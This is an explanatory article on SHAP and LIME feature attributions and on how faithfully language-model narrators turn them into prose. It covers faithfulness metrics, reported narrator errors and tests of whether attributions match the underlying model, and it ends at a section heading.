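# Two layers of faithfulness when a language model narrates a feature attribution

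## From a prediction to an attribution to a paragraph of prose

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that explains one prediction of a statistical model by dividing it up among the model's inputs. When a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the attribution shows how much the applicant's income, the size of the loan and every other input contributed to that score. Data scientists mostly compute attributions with two methods, SHAP and LIME, both about a decade old. Since about 2023, they have also used large language models to turn these lists into paragraphs that a loan applicant, a doctor or a fraud analyst can read.

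First, the underlying model makes the prediction. In credit scoring, this model is often an ensemble of decision trees, and it is separate from the language model used later. An attribution method then examines how the underlying model's output depends on each input and returns the attribution. The attribution has one signed number per feature, positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed the prediction down. Finally, the narrator, a language model, receives the attribution in its prompt and writes the narration. The narrator usually cannot query the underlying model, so it can use only the prompt and its general knowledge.

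### Dividing up one prediction

Real credit models have a dozen inputs or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, where income and loan are both in thousands:

Risk = 0.8 − 0.01 × income + 0.01 × loan

Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and wants a loan of 20. The risk is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. To explain why it is 0.6 rather than some other value, an attribution method needs a baseline, a reference input to compare against. Suppose the baseline is the lender's average applicant, who has an income of 60, a loan of 10 and a risk of 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3. The attribution has to divide the 0.3 difference in risk between income and loan size. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) identify this difference between prediction and baseline as the quantity that most of them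 try to divide.

One way to divide the 0.30 gap in risk between the features is to turn the baseline person into the applicant one feature at a time and record how the risk changes. If income changes first, from 60 to 40 with the loan still at 10, the risk rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so income gets +0.20. Changing the loan from 10 to 20 then raises the risk to 0.6, so the loan gets +0.10. If the loan changes first, it raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.4, which is +0.10, and income then raises it to 0.6, which is +0.20. Both orders give the same attributions, and they add up to the full gap.

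The two orders give the same attributions only because the formula is a plain sum. Suppose the lender added a penalty of 0.10 for anyone with an income under 50 and a loan over 15. The applicant's risk would be 0.7. If income changes first, each feature gets +0.20, because the penalty takes effect when the loan changes. If the loan changes first, it gets +0.10 and income gets +0.30. Neither order is better justified, so the natural compromise is to average the two results, which gives income +0.25 and the loan +0.15.

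That average is the Shapley value: a feature's contribution averaged over every order in which one could add the features. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players, as Hart recounts in *Shapley Value* (2008). In a model the features take the place of the players. For n features, the value for feature i is

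φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

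### SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea into wide use under the name SHAP. They considered explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, and proved that only the Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus the baseline prediction sum to the model's prediction. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's number does not fall.

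The theorem settles which attribution is correct only after someone has decided what the model outputs when a feature is absent, and a credit scorer can't score an applicant without a value for income. According to its documentation, the SHAP software library simulates a missing feature by substituting the values that the feature takes in a background dataset. This dataset can be the whole training set for small problems, while for larger ones the documentation suggests a single reference row or a summary made by clustering. In the loan example, the background data was one other applicant, with an income of 60 and a loan of 10. Different background data would change the attributions for the applicant being scored.

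Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the background mean. Income gets −0.01 × (40 − 60) = +0.20, as before. Most models have no such formula, and the exact sum soon becomes impossible to compute as features are added, since a model with 280 features has 2²⁸⁰ subsets of them. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the values by a weighted regression on a sample of subsets. Its default budget for 280 features would be 2,608 samples. For models made of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the values exactly.

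LIME, introduced a year earlier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), relies on the observation that a complicated model may look simple close up, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME generates many altered copies of the input and runs the underlying model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and usually allowing only a handful of features. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. In an example with a model that predicts flu, sneezing and headache get positive weights and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one.

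LIME describes how the underlying model behaves around one input, while SHAP accounts for the distance between that input and a baseline, so the two methods can return different numbers even for the simple loan formula. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the underlying model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### What the narrator receives

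Given the attribution for the loan applicant, a language model might write this:

> The main reason for the high risk score is the applicant's income of 40,000, since a lower income leaves less room for repayments. The requested loan of 20,000 also raises the risk, though by less.

The prompts for such paragraphs now share a common form. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use a typical one in *How good is my story?*. It opens with the goal of the explanation, a short account of how SHAP works and a description of the dataset. Next comes a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values, ignoring sign. Each row has the feature's name, its SHAP value, its value for this case, its average in the training data and a few words on what it means. In their example, a model predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match, and one row shows that the team scored 2 goals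 against an average of 1.3, with a SHAP value of 0.134. The predicted probability follows the table, and then come the rules. The style rules call for a coherent story of about ten sentences with no lists. The content rules require the narrator to make each feature's rank and direction clear and to suggest briefly why the feature might have had that effect.

Later systems change this procedure only slightly. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the same sequence of prediction, SHAP values, ranking and structured prompt as a unified pipeline. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026; XAI is short for explainable AI) keeps the layout of the prompt but has the narrator revise its draft using comments on faithfulness and coherence. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tell the narrator to act as a credit risk officer and ask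 for only two or three sentences.

Pratama and Tseng give the narrator the top four of 17 features as the drivers of the individual case. By their measurement, the four largest carry on average 72.3% of the total size of an applicant's SHAP values. Shortening the list makes sense, since readers don't want a paragraph about 17 features, but on average more than a quarter of the attribution never reaches the narrator.

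### Descriptions and narratives

Researchers distinguish two kinds of text that a narrator can produce. *GraphXAIN* (2024) defines an XAI description as text that presents the key features as plain facts without context, and an XAI narrative as a structured, story-like account of how the features relate to one another and lead to the outcome. A description of the loan attribution would read: "Income (40,000) contributed +0.20. Loan (20,000) contributed +0.10." The two-sentence narration above is a small narrative because it gives a reason, namely that a lower income leaves less room for repayments.

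That reason is sensible, but it isn't in the attribution. The formula gives income a weight of −0.01 and includes nothing about a household budget. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and keep them separate from faithfulness, because readers can't check them against the SHAP table and can only judge whether they are reasonable.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that readers need narratives because a list of contributions leaves them to piece the story together themselves. They want explanations to have continuous structure, cause and effect, and fluent, varied language. The narrative in their own example reads well, but it makes a story by adding a sequence that the attribution doesn't contain. The attribution is for a credit applicant aged 22 who wants to borrow 3,632 euros.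 The amount has a SHAP value of +0.13, towards bad credit risk, and the applicant's age has −0.12, towards good. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, and then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back. A Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the features, so the attribution has no first or second step.

### Why people build them

Pratama and Tseng point out that in most jurisdictions rejected loan applicants have a right to know why they were turned down, and that neither the applicant nor the loan officer will read a vector of signed numbers. A person could write the explanation by hand, and some do, but not for thousands of cases.

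In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) built one of the first systems to turn feature attributions into narratives automatically. They called these narratives SHAPstories. Random forests (ensembles of decision trees) predicted football awards, pupils' mathematics results and creditworthiness. They prompted GPT-4 to explain each prediction in a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, using the features with the largest SHAP values.

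Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists did in 77.8%. The public saw the story and an overview of the dataset's features, while the data scientists also saw the SHAP values. The public had no means of checking the stories, so the higher figure measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is whether or not it is true. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not hold.

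A further survey of 68 people gives better evidence that prose helps people understand an attribution. Asked to pick the sentence that best summed up why an applicant had received a good or poor rating, 83.8% chose correctly after reading a story, compared with 33.8% after looking at a SHAP plot. The gap was smaller on a question about what would happen if certain features changed, at 64.7% against 48.5%.

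By 2026 such systems were in daily use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. A tree-based model uses 280 features to score 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts have time to investigate about 100. An early version showed analysts SHAP charts, which they found slow to read and hard to follow without knowing how the bank had defined each feature. Now TreeSHAP supplies the ten largest contributions, and a language model on the bank's own hardware describes them in prose. The analyst reads about a sudden spike in inflows compared with the account's longer history, instead of "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34".

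This helps a person with a queue of alerts, but the narrator does more than translate the SHAP values. In one of the bank's sample outputs, it lists a customer's five open accounts and history of more than 32 years, then adds that someone may be trying to use established accounts for illicit purposes. An analyst did confirm that the customer was a mule, but the narrator supplied the motive itself, because the SHAP values could only show that those features had moved the score.

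Simpler mistakes happen too. In the loan story that Martens and colleagues print as a showcase, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the table beside it lists the housing as rented. Anyone with the table can catch that mistake. A mistake in the SHAP values themselves would be much harder to catch, because a narrator that copied every number correctly would repeat it in the same confident prose. A reader who wants to rely on a narration therefore needs to check both that the prose matches the numbers and that the numbers match the model.

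## Whether the narration matches the attribution

Checking the prose against the numbers is the easier half of the job, because anyone who has both can compare them without running the underlying model. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, defined the comparison formally. They worked with text classifiers, whose features are the words of a film review or a news article, and they wrote the two steps as functions:

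e(W, m) = S

v(W, S) = S_V

W is the input and m is the underlying model. The attribution method e, or explainer, turns these into the attribution S. The verbaliser v, or narrator, then turns S into the narration S_V. Only the first line includes m. The attribution is already fixed when the narrator starts, so the explainer's faithfulness to the model is "extrinsic to the verbalization".

The narrator can still translate S well or badly, and Feldhus and colleagues coined the term explainer-faithfulness for how well it does so. A plainer name is narration faithfulness, meaning how well the narration matches the attribution it was given. A narration is unfaithful in this sense if, for example, it names a word that isn't in the input or gets the direction of a contribution wrong. Attribution faithfulness is how well the attribution matches the underlying model's behaviour.

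A narration can also be correct but include very little of the attribution, so Feldhus and colleagues added a measure called coverage. It is the total absolute value of the contributions mentioned in the narration, divided by the total absolute value of all contributions. In the simple loan example, income contributes +0.20 and the loan +0.10, so a narration that mentions only income has a coverage of 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%. Feldhus and colleagues don't aim for 100%, because a sentence about every word would overwhelm the reader.

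Templates are faithful by design. Feldhus and colleagues wrote fixed sentences with gaps and filled the gaps with words chosen by their attribution scores. They compared these with prose by GPT-3.5, which received the text with a score in brackets after each word. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then guessed what the classifier had predicted. On film reviews, they were right 94.1% of the time with GPT-3.5's prose and 87.5% with the templates. On news articles, the templates did better, at 79.5% against 77.6%, but readers still rated GPT-3.5's prose more helpful, at 5.6 against 4.7 out of 7.

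The preferred prose was less reliable. GPT-3.5, which wrote it, did not capture the numbers faithfully, and on film reviews it interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of cases. The label "negative sentiment" seems to have caused the errors, because accuracy was 100% on news articles, which have no such label. In one review, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

### Scoring with a second language model

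Checking every narration against its table by hand is slow, so researchers now use a second language model, the extractor, to read the narrations. In the method of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, the extractor receives the narration and a list of the model's features, but no SHAP values. For each feature the narration mentions, it returns the implied rank, the sign of the contribution and the feature's value (blank if the narration gives none). A short program then compares these entries with the table. Sign accuracy is the share of signs that match, and rank and value accuracy are defined the same way.

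For the two-sentence loan narration quoted earlier, the extractor should return income as the most important feature, with a value of 40,000, and the loan as the second, with a value of 20,000, both raising the risk. The narration would then score 100% on all three measures. If it had called the loan the main reason, rank accuracy would be 0%, because both features would be in the wrong place.

Papers differ on how to score feature values that the narration omits. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave them out of the calculation, while *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* counts them as correct. If a narration gives values for two of four features and gets one wrong, its value accuracy is 50% under the first rule and 75% under the second, so small differences in value accuracy between papers mean little.

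The extractor can make mistakes too. To test theirs, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narrations, and the extractor found an error in every one. They also ran it on 60 narrations they had written themselves. It flagged eight, and seven of those were wrong or ambiguous. This is good evidence that an extractor detects a badly garbled narration, but weaker evidence that it would detect a single error in an otherwise accurate one. Some narrations also don't give a definite ranking to extract. In a football example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, ball possession "slightly" improved a team's odds and its shots gave a "minor" boost, so a careful reader could rank either feature above the other.

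Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, skipped the extraction and asked a language model to grade each narration against the attribution. At first the grader often missed that a contribution's direction was wrong if the values were right. With a revised prompt, it agreed with human labels in 96% of 50 test cases, but the researchers had tuned the prompt on those same cases. It then gave every narration in a set about malware in PDF files an accuracy of zero, probably because they used words such as "larger" and the grader had no information about the size of other files. Extraction has the advantage that a person can look up which entry failed and why.

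All of these scores compare the prose with the SHAP table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say that their scores also capture faithfulness to the underlying model, but only "in the assumption that the SHAP table is itself fully faithful". *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* makes the same assumption. Without that assumption, the scores measure only how accurately the narration reports the table. If a lender replaced its credit model but kept using the old SHAP tables, the narrations' scores would not change.

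### Scores in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Five narrators each explained 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. The prompt gave them the three features with the largest SHAP values. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Narrator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
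|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copy values fairly well, but the small ones often get the sign wrong. The extractor is unlikely to be responsible, because it misread only one of about 300 signs in a manual check of 100 narrations.

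Most of the sign errors are what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In 86% of sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both count in the applicant's favour. Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described such values correctly 80% to 94% of the time.

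The decision being explained can also pull the narration away from the attribution. In a third of the student cases, all three features pushed towards passing, but the model still had to explain why the student had to take remedial classes. Both Mistral models described some of these strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. Narrators also favor common sense over the attribution when researchers deliberately give them inverted tables.

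Averages per feature also make narrations look more reliable than they are, since one wrong entry is enough to mislead the reader. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* started from 100 narrations with average accuracies of 90.0% for rank, 95.8% for sign and 99.0% for value, but 31 of them contained at least one error. All 100 came from the worst of four runs, which the researchers chose to leave room for improvement. After two rounds of feedback and revision with Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three narrations still had a reported error. However, the same model wrote the revisions and extracted the entries for the final score, so an error it missed would count as a success.

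Tests of other systems give similar figures. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, built a chat assistant that calls explanation tools and puts their output into words. They measured its "response-to-tool faithfulness", meaning whether an answer preserves the tool's information without adding unsupported claims. Human judges marked the answers to 71 questions as faithful or not, and the assistant scored 93.6% on questions about a sentiment classifier and 91.5% on questions about a heart rate predictor. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool for examining language models. The tool's automatic checker verified 59 of 68 items (86.8%) in explanations of attributions.

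Nguyen and colleagues wrote the correct tool outputs for their test by hand, so they could measure faithfulness to those outputs without checking whether any attribution method had described a model correctly. They acknowledge this limit, warning that an answer can be faithful to a tool's output "even when that output is incomplete or misleading".

High averages don't guarantee that a given system will work. Pratama and Tseng built their credit-risk narrator the way the literature recommends, and it failed a minimal faithfulness check. They argue that a wrong narration is worse than a wrong table because readers prefer narrations.

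### What a perfect score leaves unchecked

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, one of the loan narrations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% for value, sign and rank. The narration tells an applicant why the bank refused a 48-month loan. It leaves out most of the features, adds reasons that aren't in the attribution and makes claims about what caused the refusal, but none of this affected its score.

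The narration mentions four of the 17 features that the underlying model used. Leaving out small contributions is not a fault in itself, and Zytek and colleagues score completeness separately from accuracy so that a short narration can still count as accurate. But deciding what counts as complete is difficult. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* counts how many of the three features in the prompt each narration mentions, and the narrators' averages run from 94.3% to 99.9%. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical explanations, instead measures the share of the SHAP attribution that the narration covers, and reports 94.2%. The two measures can differ a lot. Pratama and Tseng's narrator receives only the top four features, so narrations that mention all four are complete by feature count but cover only about 72% of the attribution on average.

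Ten omitted features at +0.02 each add up to +0.20, as much as income contributes in the simple loan example. A narration can leave them out and still be faithful if it presents the features it lists as the largest ones. If it presents those features as the whole explanation, it contradicts the attribution and should lose marks, even if every entry is correct.

The refused applicant also reads that a low checking balance "signals limited financial cushion, which raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments". Readers can judge for themselves whether people with low balances generally have less financial cushion, but the rest of the sentence is a claim about how the assessment worked. The model was a random forest, which doesn't reason about an applicant's ability to repay, and the SHAP value shows only that the balance pushed the score up.

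Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues treat all such additions as outside the scope of faithfulness. That seems right for general claims about the world, but a made-up account of the model's reasoning should count as an error, because that reasoning is what the narration is supposed to explain.

No one yet has a good automatic test for added reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. When they rewrote 47 reasons to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for all but five. The results were inconsistent on faulty reasons that the narrators had produced themselves, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* dropped the measure after a pilot. Banning added reasons would also remove material that readers value. In Feldhus and colleagues' study, readers rated the usefulness of associations and context at 4.5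 out of 5.

The claims about causes are harder to judge. The narration calls the length of the loan "the single strongest driver of the denial", but SHAP values divide up the score, and the bank refuses a loan when the score passes a threshold. In the simple loan example, the applicant has a risk of 0.6, with +0.20 from an income of 40 and +0.10 from a loan of 20. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.45, an income of 60 would have avoided the refusal by bringing the risk down to 0.4, so it's fair to say that the low income caused it. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.35, the attribution is the same, but neither raising the income to 60 nor cutting the loan to 10 would have been enough.

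Knowing the threshold is not always enough to predict what changing a feature would do. In the version of the formula with a penalty, income has a SHAP value of +0.25, but raising it to 60 would lower the risk by 0.30, because the penalty would also disappear. Someone has to run the model again to find out. The refused applicant nevertheless reads that the most effective next step is to ask for a much shorter loan. The narrator gave this advice because its instructions were to explain why the bank denied the loan and what the applicant should do next.

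Readers may also mistake a feature's contribution to the score for a cause of the outcome. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts long-term unemployment, where being 56 or older contributes to a high risk score. People are likely to conclude that age itself raises the risk of staying unemployed, which the attribution doesn't establish. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) lists this confusion of attribution with causal inference among the known risks of narrations.

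Current scoring has no grade for a narration that reports every entry correctly but still misleads. Zytek and colleagues earlier proposed one, "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently.

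## Whether the attribution matches the model

People can check a narration against the attribution, but they have no similar table for checking the attribution itself. A credit model returns a score for any applicant but doesn't list how much each feature contributed. People can run the model as often as they like, but they need an attribution method to turn the scores into contributions, and that method's output is what they are trying to check.

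Defining attribution faithfulness as how well the attribution matches the underlying model's behaviour also leaves much unspecified. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that only a definite claim can be accurate, and that a list of signed numbers isn't one on its own. A value of +0.20 for income could be a prediction of what happens if income changes, or only a sign that income matters more than the loan. They show that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

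### Three meanings of faithfulness

An attribution matches the model in the weakest sense if its values and the baseline prediction add up to the model's prediction. Sarpong and Commey call this completeness. Exact SHAP values always have it, but so do many useless attributions. For example, in the simple loan formula, where the prediction is 0.30 above the baseline, assigning +5.00 to income and −4.70 to the loan also satisfies completeness.

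In a stronger sense, an attribution matches the model if its numbers predict how the output changes when someone changes the input. If the loan's attribution is +0.10, cutting the loan from 20 to the baseline's 10 should lower the risk by 0.10, and in the simple formula it does. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again. Most published tests are of this kind, including all eight that Shanklin and colleagues analyse.

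In the most demanding sense, an attribution matches the model if its numbers reflect how the model computes its output. Two programs can return the same score for every applicant even if one adds up the terms of a formula and the other looks up the answer in a giant table. Kernel SHAP and LIME only run the model and record its outputs, so they can't distinguish the two programs. Sarpong and Commey list this insensitivity as a desirable property, called implementation invariance. It is another reason such an attribution can't support a sentence about which feature the model used first.

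### One attribution, three models

Even exact Shapley values can add up correctly and still be poor predictors of how a model's output changes. For example, suppose a model has two features, A and B, and outputs 1 only if both are present. The baseline has neither, so its output is 0. Adding the first feature changes nothing, and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

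The two values add up to 1, as they should, and there is no sampling error. But nothing in them reveals that either feature alone does nothing. Two quite different models have the same attribution:

| Model | Output with both | Output with one | Shapley values | Drop if one feature goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds 0.5 for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
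| Needs either feature | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

A narration that says the two features contributed equally is true of all three models. Most readers would probably picture the middle one.

A test called infidelity measures the problem as the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts when some features are removed and the change that actually occurs. Suppose the test removes only A, only B or both, with equal probability. For the model that needs both features, the Shapley values predict that removing A or B alone lowers the output by 0.5, but the real drop is 1. They correctly predict a drop of 1 when both are removed. The infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17.

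Giving each feature two-thirds instead lowers the infidelity to 0.11, the lowest possible value for this test, but the attribution then adds up to 1.33 rather than 1. For this model, no attribution can both add up to 1 and have the lowest infidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues show how the same problem could affect a rejected loan applicant. US lenders must send rejected applicants a notice giving the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons by their Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

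The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points evenly between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries instead. But fixing either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the listed reasons would. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

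Ranking each feature by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are wrong, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must be justified by what the notice is for, and they don't offer a general rule.

### Deletion and insertion

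The best-known tests of attribution faithfulness remove or restore features in the order the attribution ranks them. A deletion test starts with the original input and replaces the highest-ranked feature with a supposedly neutral value. The tester records the model's score after each replacement and continues down the ranking until none of the original input is left. The faster the score falls, the better the attribution does. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

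In the simple loan example, suppose the tester replaces features with the average applicant's values. If income is replaced first, the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.3. If the loan is replaced first, the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The ranking that puts income first therefore scores better, which agrees with the SHAP values.

Now suppose the tester uses zero as the neutral value. Removing the income raises the risk to 1.0, because lending to someone with no income is very risky, while removing the loan lowers the risk to 0.4. The ranking that puts the loan first now scores better, although the applicant and the formula are the same.

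Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this problem affects linear models in general. If the tester replaces features with zero, the methods with the best possible deletion scores include Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input. If the tester adds random noise instead, the best-scoring methods include saliency, which uses only the slope at the input.

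They found the same instability in practice when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The deletion rankings changed greatly across 11 ways of replacing pixels, including noise, a single colour and shuffled patches.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the model had trained on. The test therefore mostly measured how the classifier handles such images.

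More natural replacements can restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the deleted background, it paints more snow. They propose a replacement image made for each classifier, designed so that the classifier's last layer receives no information. This image removes more information than the usual replacements and stays closer to the training images.

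Another option is to train the model to handle missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learned to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. This is the developers' own account, and the approach doesn't help a bank whose existing credit scorer has never seen an application without an income.

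### How far the tests agree

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It compares 13 attribution methods on models that read documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. Several faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in similar orders. Two metrics were no use. Infidelity gave nearly every method the same score, and monotonicity was usually zero because even the slightest noise made a method fail it.

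However, Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values in all the tests and in the attribution methods that needed them. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the source of disagreement that Picard and colleagues had found. The result from Saifullah and colleagues is good evidence that different tests agree when they represent a missing feature the same way, but it doesn't help decide what that representation should be.

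*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports weaker agreement. Its metric measures how well a predictor built from the attributions reproduces the model's output. The metric's rank correlation with infidelity, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.43 when the dataset and model were the same. Its correlation was 0.45 with a metric that replaces random groups of features and checks whether their summed attributions track the change in output. These tests overlap, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

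### Comparing explanations with random words

Deleting almost any words from a sentence damages it, so a large change in a model's output is weak evidence that an explanation found the words the model relied on. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each explanation with random selections of the same size. The test keeps the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that the attribution ranks highest, deletes the rest, and measures how much of the model's original prediction remains.

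In the paper's worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text at all. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. The test repeats this calculation with 50 random sets of words. If the explanation preserves more of the signal than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

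Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets, with one attribution method based on attention weights and another based on gradients, which makes 56 combinations. In 18 of them the win rate was below 50%, so random words did better than the explanation. The gradient method accounts for 14 of the 18. It often gave the most importance to function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

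The count of 18 slightly overstates the problem, because six of those win rates are within three points of 50% and hard to distinguish from chance. Others are clearly bad, and the lowest was 29.5%, for GPT-2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The results also depend on whether the test deletes the other words or replaces them with words from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on the same task, the attention method's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were nearly the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the explanation. This seems right, because neither version is obviously correct.

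None of the 56 combinations used SHAP or LIME, so the 18 failures don't give an error rate for the attributions that narrators usually receive. A smaller test on an older model, BERT, included LIME, which ranked first of four methods on short film reviews but third on long ones.

### Importance and direction

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on features inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to extract 32,768 features from GPT-2 Small. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. The linear probe received all the features. The other, a small neural network, received only the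 116 that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

To check the SHAP values, they strengthened each of these 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured whether the model moved towards the word "wonderful" or towards "awful". The size of this shift is the feature's importance, and its sign is the feature's direction. These are the rank correlations between the average SHAP values and the measured effects:

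| Probe | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP had modest success in identifying which features mattered, but no detectable success in identifying the direction of their effects, since neither figure for direction is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Averaging probably explains part of the failure on direction. For a linear probe, as for the loan formula, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background. The positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average is mostly chance. The probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, correlated with direction at 0.41.

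Narrations explain single cases, so the results for individual sentences are more relevant to them. In those results, SHAP's correlation with direction was better but still low, at 0.09 to 0.14.

The test could also make SHAP look worse than it is, because the SHAP values explained the probes while the interventions changed GPT-2's choice of words. A feature could influence one and not the other, so SHAP could describe the probe correctly and still fail the test. The study is therefore a reason for caution about reading SHAP values as causes inside a language model, but it is weaker evidence about how well SHAP describes a credit scorer.

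Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had come from. When they added a phrase with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the changed features, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52.

They also found that SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely than any of them agreed with the interventions. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that their results are right.

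Direction matters so much in a narration because it is hard to leave out. A narrator can be vague about rank by writing that the loan "also" played a part, but it can hardly mention the loan without saying whether it raised or lowered the risk. If the attribution has the wrong sign, a narration that repeats it can still score 100% for sign accuracy. An applicant who acts on that narration could make their next application worse.

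### What SHAP values cannot settle

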